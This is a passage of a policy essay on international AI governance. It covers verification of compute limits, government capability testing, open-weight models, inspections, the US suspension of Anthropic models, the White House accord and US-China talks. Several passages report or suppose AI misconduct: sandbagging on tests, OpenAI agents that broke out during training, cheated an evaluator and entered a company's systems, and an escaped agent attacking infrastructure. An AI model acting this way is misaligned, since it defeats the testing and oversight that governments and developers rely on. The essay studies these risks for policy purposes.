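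The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wrote in August 2026 that, by an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical verification. A single advanced server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack can cost more than $3 million, and a good cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. These sums are small compared with the price of a frontier data centre, so a shortage of people and interested governments has probably held the work back more than cost has.

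Interest has grown since July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on such tools. A company that slows down alone risks falling behind less cautious rivals, so it would want proof that they were slowing down too (Fortune, 2026). But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

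### Why tests of finished models can mislead

Capability tests are the alternative trigger, one that better training methods do not make obsolete. Britain's AISI, for example, tests models with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take an expert 20 hours. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete the attack, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Governments could agree that any model able to do this should trigger a meeting or a delay.

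Government testers already have some experience. The US government's testing centre had carried out about 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to the Romanian report *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* in Jurnalul. The centre did not say which models it had tested.

A good score shows that a model can do a task under test conditions. A model that can do the task may still score badly because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, or because it performed below its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The OpenAI agents that broke out in July had cheated an evaluator, so an inspector cannot assume that a system will cooperate.

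The developer may distort the result too. Harack (2026) warns in *AI Verification* that a company that knows the questions can "teach to the test" and produce a model that passes without being safe. Inspectors would have to keep some tests secret to prevent this, and they might want to keep others secret because a test on biological weapons can itself contain dangerous knowledge. Tests can also overstate the danger, because a simulated company network may be easier to attack than a real one with people defending it.

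Even a sound test may not cover the version of a model that is sold. AISI found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final configuration before the model went on sale. OpenAI also had no duty to act on what the testers found.

Governments would still need to decide what score is too high. Baker and colleagues point out that even if an inspector proved that a model scored below some limit, the limit might have little to do with the risk.

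According to *AI #197*, by the commentator thezvi, OpenAI has suggested another measure, the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a better model. The result would be harder to dispute than that of a simulated attack, and would show how quickly a company was progressing. But a minister could not use it to judge whether a model could hack into a bank. Companies would also have to measure it on the same text and keep that text out of their training data.

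### Models that anyone can download

No authority can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best such model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In August, the Institute for Progress had put the usual lag at around eight months. The estimates depend on which tests and models are compared, but either lag leaves governments little time to act before open-weight models catch up.

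If a closed model crossed a threshold in January, a comparable open-weight model might be free to download by April. A new institution could easily take longer than that to respond. To be effective, it would have to test open-weight models before release, and since the strongest ones are Chinese, it would need access to Chinese developers.

Testing a model before release would still leave a gap, because users can alter it afterwards. Gomes notes that removing safeguards can take very little computation, but the EU's guidelines place a developer's duties only on those who change a model significantly. Many smaller models also fall below the compute level at which the EU's strictest duties begin, and people can run them on their own machines, where no cloud company monitors their use.

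Gomes nevertheless argues against simply restricting open-weight models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and nine of those offer no AI chips, so most other countries need downloaded models if they want AI of their own. Restrictions without an alternative would push users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised services, which inspectors would find even harder to detect. Gomes would instead build the safeguards into chips that can record and prove what they have been used for.

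Features built into modern chips could help with a company that runs a dangerous model for millions of customers, because it needs a data centre full of those chips. They would help much less with someone using an ordinary computer, or with the millions of older chips that lack them. The argument about dependence is a good reason to keep most open-weight models legal, but it does not refute the case for holding back the few that could do severe harm.

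Open weights make testing easier for an inspector, because anyone can examine the model thoroughly, including its inner workings, without the developer's permission. But if the results are alarming, the inspector cannot recall or alter the copies others have already downloaded.

### Reports from companies and their staff

Incident reports can reveal failures that no test anticipated, and they require no new technology. But they depend on the company's candour, and the UN brief concludes that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. An inspector who could read the logs behind a report might be able to tell whether the company had described the incident fully or had left similar ones out.

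Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use. A large training project involves many people, and one engineer may know about a secret run that no satellite could detect. But nobody can say how often such a person would come forward, which depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. In a small military project, staff may support the secrecy or fear prison, and a foreign inspectorate could do little to protect them.

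Inspectors can interview staff, compare their accounts and follow up on contradictions, but skilled liars may go undetected. Baker and colleagues say that better lie detection might help, but that governments could abuse it.

### Inspection against secrecy

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* recounts that instruments could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, and that each visit was also a chance to spy. The two sides could not settle this and other differences, so the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

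AI inspectors would raise the same fear. To confirm that a training run had stayed below a limit, they might ask how many chips a site had, how the chips were connected and how busy they were. From the answers they could work out how fast a country could mobilise its computing power, which sites did secret work and how a leading company organised its research. An analyst could learn this even from summary figures by combining them with satellite images and hiring records. AI makes such analysis easier, so as inspection tools get better at catching cheats, they may also become more useful for spying, and governments may become less willing to accept them.

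Computer scientists hope to separate the two. AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have shown how organisations can inspect code together and run it on each other's private data, seeing only the result. Harack thinks the security features in recent Nvidia chips are good enough to do this for commercial models. They are probably not good enough for state secrets, because their designers did not expect an attack by a great power. For state secrets, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the two sides would build and guard together, but engineers have not yet worked out how to keep it safe from both.

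Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes the most extensive inspections. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading companies, with read-only access to their messages, code and computing logs. They could enforce quite detailed rules, such as a ban on letting AI systems conduct AI research without human supervision.

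The objection is that each country would give its rival its companies' most valuable secrets. According to the article, these secrets leak anyway, since staff change jobs and foreign spies can bribe people or break into networks. This is partly true, but a spy may take years to obtain what an inspector could read on the first day. Access to a company's code could also show a rival where its security is weak. Many data centres serve both military and civilian customers, so a government would probably exclude some sites from inspection. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment so that inspections remain possible later.

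Intrusive inspection may still be the only option if governments want firm limits soon. The Institute for Progress also thinks an agreement today would probably require large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres, which is why it wants investment in better tools.

Governments could begin with a less demanding agreement. *Proving the Negative* considers one in which the United States and China would give each other advance notice of every training run above a set size, without limiting what either could build. Inspectors would need chip counts and tamper-proof logs, but would seldom need to see the model. A country that expected a small lead to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to join, because it would lose the advantage of surprise. Researchers from China and Western countries are discussing the options together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude in *US-China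 Verification of Frontier AI* that practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will need more research and testing.

As in 1963, governments would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. An agreement limited to data centres above 10 MW would exempt most businesses and rely on the checks that work best today. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that takes 29,000 chips now would take 10,000 in about seven months. After that, a developer could reproduce it at a site too small for the agreement to cover.

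## The United States, China and the leading companies

According to the UN scientific panel, the United States holds 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China holds 15 per cent. If every country except these two joined an inspection scheme, it would cover about 10 per cent of that computing power. Adding China would raise the share to about 25 per cent, and adding the United States instead would raise it to about 85 per cent.

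These shares are a rough guide because American companies also run data centres abroad and Chinese companies rent chips in third countries. A host government could let inspectors into some of those buildings, but the engineers, test records and unreleased models would mostly stay under American or Chinese law.

In 2026 the Trump administration rejected international supervision of AI, while using its own powers to decide who could use or test American models. It also opened talks with China that have produced an emergency channel and an unwritten understanding about military AI.

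### Why the administration rejects global governance

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the fullest official explanation at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

Kratsios argued that policies built around speculative risks hold back competition, protect the companies already in the lead and keep developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI with nuclear power, which he thought could have brought abundance if people had not abandoned it. He also said that AI policy "must be local" because it has to suit particular people, and he warned against international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Finally, he distrusted central control, arguing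 that officials who manage AI in the name of safety make it more likely that someone will use it for tyranny.

Supporters of an international agency usually pay too little attention to the worry about tyranny. A body that could enter every laboratory and block the release of any model would be well worth capturing. The danger is much smaller if the body only audits national regulators, as international aviation inspectors do.

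The United States already accepts international arrangements that are neither symbolic nor a surrender of sovereignty. The other members of the Financial Action Task Force review American controls on money laundering, and American aviation officials judge whether foreign aviation authorities meet international standards. In both cases the United States helped to write the rules and still decides how to apply them at home.

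Kratsios favours national rules for particular uses and industries, with protection for children, workers and intellectual property. His government endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which required so little that endorsing it hardly conflicted with his speech.

Much of the speech was about exports. Kratsios announced loans and technical volunteers to help developing countries adopt American AI, and promised that these countries could run it within their borders and under their own control. That promise is credible for a country that runs a downloaded model on its own chips, but less so for one that depends on an American company's online service, as Anthropic's customers learned four months later.

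### How Washington suspended a model

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US government barring all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban included foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company complied by disabling both models for every customer. The letter gave no details of the security concern behind the ban.

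According to the South African news site TechCentral, researchers at Amazon had found a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said they had only asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The model found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that less capable models from its rivals could do the same.

The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some "trusted" American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Under terms set out by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and reported in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these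 and future models.

OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order to Anthropic as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The order shows that a government with authority over a developer can cut off worldwide access to a frontier model within hours. None of the international bodies that leaders proposed in 2026 would clearly have that power.

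A supervisory body sets rules and checks whether others follow them before it acts. The Commerce Department instead acted without a published standard and worked out the terms with one company afterwards. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). The R Street Institute, an American think tank, warned that officials now had a "standing policy tool" to use against any company that became inconvenient.

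### How Britain lost early access and regained it

In September the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior American official said the policy applied to every new frontier model because "they're American companies".

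In practice, the companies seem to have been less consistent. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee chair that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic, however, had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1, which it launched on 1 September.

The administration had changed its mind by 11 October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Reuters, in *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, interpreted the change as a softer American stance on international safety work. Narayan was cautious about how long it would last, saying in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* that anyone who relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

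A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit describes AISI as the best-funded government agency that regularly tests powerful models. If a request from the White House can interrupt its work, a new UN evaluation unit would be at least as vulnerable to such requests. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. AISI would then have a legal right to see the model before British customers did, but an American company could still release it in the United States first.

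### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang, then head of the chip-maker Nvidia. Google, Meta and xAI did not join the Paris Call six weeks later, so the accord includes more of the leading American AI companies than the Call does.

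Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers of control:

- the company monitors each model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board receives all the reports and sees that problems are fixed

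Under the first layer, companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. This responds directly to the summer's incidents, and it applies during training, the stage at which OpenAI's agents broke out.

The accord requires little after a bad report. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. The developer will probably choose its own auditors, and their findings go to its board. The four layers include no duty to inform the government or the public, and they set no capability threshold at which a company must stop.

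Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The same article quotes Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" because every major American laboratory had committed to it (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

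The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law. *Incumbent Advantage*, from the newsletter AI Central, is suspicious of this suggestion. It argues that the six companies already operate such controls, so a law based on the accord would require little new from them while burdening smaller rivals and developers of open-weight models. That is a real risk, but a law could avoid most of it by applying only to frontier models.

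On 9 October a new AI task force that Trump had created said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to Reuters. This would give the government information that companies can keep to themselves under the accord, but without a penalty for failing to report, the requirement would not differ much from a request.

### What the company leaders want

Most of the leading executives say they want more government supervision than Trump has offered. They disagree about who should hold the power.

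In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American brokers under government oversight and is funded by them. AI companies would fund the new body, and independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats. It would test frontier models for cyber and biological dangers and for deception. At first, companies would volunteer their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year, TechCentral reports.

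Amodei prefers a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with legal power to block unsafe models, and made that case in a June essay. In a July article in the Financial Times, Altman called for an international forum under American leadership. He also supported Hassabis's plan, which Musk called "a good starting point".

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the American communications regulator, objects to the voluntary stage. He says international bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force worked because failing to comply carried real penalties. Hassabis's later stage would partly meet this objection, since exclusion from the American market is a heavy penalty, though less so for a Chinese developer that earns little there. Hassabis wants the tests to apply to every frontier model from any country, but TechCentral notes that he does not explain how an American body would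 make Chinese companies submit theirs.

Chinese laboratories may not want to accept international supervision. Tang Jie, who founded the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access to AI, not from technical barriers. An American body could forbid American companies to use an untested open-weight model, but people elsewhere would still download it.

Hassabis's body and Amodei's agency would both be part of the American system, and other countries would have no seat. TechCentral points out that no African government would have a say in which models reached its market. Altman's forum would include other governments, but his position has shifted since May 2023, when he and his co-founders proposed an international authority that could inspect any project above a threshold. An American-led forum is easier to set up than such an authority, but it would be harder for China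 to join.

Huang, who has since resigned, and Zuckerberg opposed a slowdown, while Amodei, Altman and Musk called for one in September. Nvidia has a clear commercial interest in opposing a slowdown, because companies that train fewer models need fewer chips. Huang and Zuckerberg could sign the White House accord without changing their position, since none of its four steps requires anyone to slow down.

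### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking competition law. An agreement among rivals to hold back their products usually harms customers, and American courts treat many such agreements as illegal whatever the motive.

On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). To win, the subscribers would have to show that the companies made an agreement, because executives can hold the same opinion without conspiring. Anthropic and OpenAI released new models four days after the suit, which makes a pact to slow down harder to prove.

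Even if the suit fails, it could discourage cooperation. A company's lawyers may advise against sharing test results or discussing when to pause, especially if the regulator doubts the companies' motives. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has described their safety campaign as an attempt to lock out competitors, according to AI Central. The White House accord makes this concern more pressing because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The president's signature does not by itself exempt those meetings from the law.

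Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could identify subjects that companies can discuss without legal risk, such as how to isolate a model during testing, but it probably would not protect a joint decision to delay products.

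Legislation would solve the antitrust problem more cleanly, because a company that delays a model when the law requires it is not colluding with anyone. It would also bind rivals that had refused to join a voluntary pact. The antitrust problem is therefore mainly an argument against leaving a slowdown to the companies. An American waiver would also have no force in Europe, which has its own competition law.

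### The September agreement with China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the two presidents endorsed human control over nuclear launches that November. The current talks began in September 2026 as part of the trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the most prominent American official in the talks.

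Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints their statements side by side. They are almost identical, but the White House wrote "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese government wrote "AI". The White House had announced that both sides agreed to use the new term.

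If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake this for a deliberate attack by the US government. With a warning system, US officials could call promptly to explain what had happened, and the call could help engineers on both sides stop the agent.

The two governments have not explained which incidents would justify a call or what each would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Nor has anyone said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests in July entered the systems of an American company, so it is unclear whether Washington would have had to report them. The arrangement does not include third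 countries, so if an agent attacked a bank in Barbados, the Barbadian government might not be told.

Trump also set limits on cooperation. "I'm not looking to open it up," he told reporters, because he believed the United States led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Xi spoke at the White House of keeping AI "always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). His words repeat the language of China's 2023 initiative.

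### What the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that before the next meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command". On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips, and China objected.

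Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) relays the official Chinese account of what they agreed on AI, and *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) collects the American remarks about it.

| Speaker | Account of human control | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Xi, in the Chinese version | The two countries should guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control" | All AI, as an aim |
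| Trump | The leaders agreed on some "joint guardrails" and both want "moderate regulations" | Not specified |
| Bessent | People should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes | All military decisions |
| Bessent, in the same interview | No "major military operation" should begin without a person involved | Large operations only |

These accounts are compatible but describe quite different commitments. Global Times reports Xi's sentence as something he urged and does not mention a military agreement. Bessent gave two versions within minutes of each other. The broader one would prevent a drone from choosing a target without a person taking part, but the narrower one probably would not, because an attack on a single vehicle is not a major operation. "Involved" is also a weak word, since an officer who only starts a system is involved in whatever it does hours later.

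The military agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A day later, the White House had not published any account of the meeting. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. By contrast, both governments put the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons in writing.

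An oral understanding may still have some value if it leads officials from both sides to define "major military action". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war. He says governments should do such work before a catastrophe. It is unclear whether officials have started on a definition, or whether the AI dialogue held a separate round in November.

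Domestic law would be firmer, but Congress has not passed the two bills Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human accountability and judgment in American military uses of AI. The Pentagon has since announced a new command for autonomous warfare.

### Whether a bilateral deal must come first

The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the figures on computing power both support Ivonne A-Baki's demand that the United States and China agree on the future of AI. If one of the two countries ignored a limit on training, the limit would mainly give that country the lead.

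Trump's reasoning shows why such a limit is difficult. "We're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" he asked in September, according to Rugaber and colleagues. A country that believes it is ahead has little reason to accept a pause, and one that believes it is behind may suspect that a pause would keep it there. Both could become more willing if the gap narrowed or if evidence showed that the race endangered them both.

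The argument for waiting for a deal between the United States and China holds for limits on what developers may build, but other work can start without one. Countries can already report incidents to one another, train testers and pay for verification tools, and better tools would make a deal easier to reach. The EU has already made binding rules for models sold there.

Waiting is also risky, because the bilateral talks are fragile. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In the same month the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and the economist Guo Shan said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that this made it harder for Trump to deliver what he had promised. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress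 might well pass rules for American laboratories before the two governments agreed on anything that an inspector could check.

Other countries should also be wary of what the United States and China might agree to. A deal that kept advanced chips and models from everyone else could suit both governments. It might slow the spread of dangerous AI, but it would leave the two countries with the most powerful systems free to keep developing them.

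### Whether a coalition can shift them

A coalition's best source of influence is the customers in its member countries. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that a billion people used America's leading AI platforms and that more than three-quarters of them were outside the United States. Many of those users pay nothing, so the foreign share of revenue may be much smaller. But by his figures, the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. They will need foreign sales to earn it back.

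OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call although the United States did not, which shows some willingness to act without their government. If several large markets required the same independent tests, these companies would have a reason to ask Congress for a matching rule, so that their American rivals faced the same costs. This route seems more promising than persuading the White House directly.

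Britain's recovery of access to American models is good evidence that an ally can sometimes succeed by asking, but weak evidence that a coalition would. Britain lobbied alone for its own institute, which tests models without political harm to Washington, and did not ask the United States to restrain a company. Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" in September but spoke of moderate regulation in November. The White House accord, an election defeat and the Paris Call all came between the two statements, and nothing identifies the Paris Call as the cause of the change.

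Dependence also limits what a coalition can demand. Its members have known since June that Washington can withdraw a model overnight, and under the November chip rules it can also restrict remote access to hardware. Nobody can withdraw Chinese open-weight models, so having them as an alternative strengthens a buyer's position with American companies. But a coalition that turned to them would rely on models from a country that has not accepted outside testing either.

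China may be harder to influence than the American companies. It has less to lose from conditions on market access, because people can use its open-weight models without buying anything. It also already uses the phrase "human control", so a coalition cannot gain much by persuading it to say so again. It would be more useful to ask for access to Chinese developers' unreleased models.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants Britain to be an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards", and to make this the main focus of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so Britain could try to get them to agree to the same text. But the G20 decides by consensus, so either country could insist on a text that asks no more of it than it was already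 willing to do.
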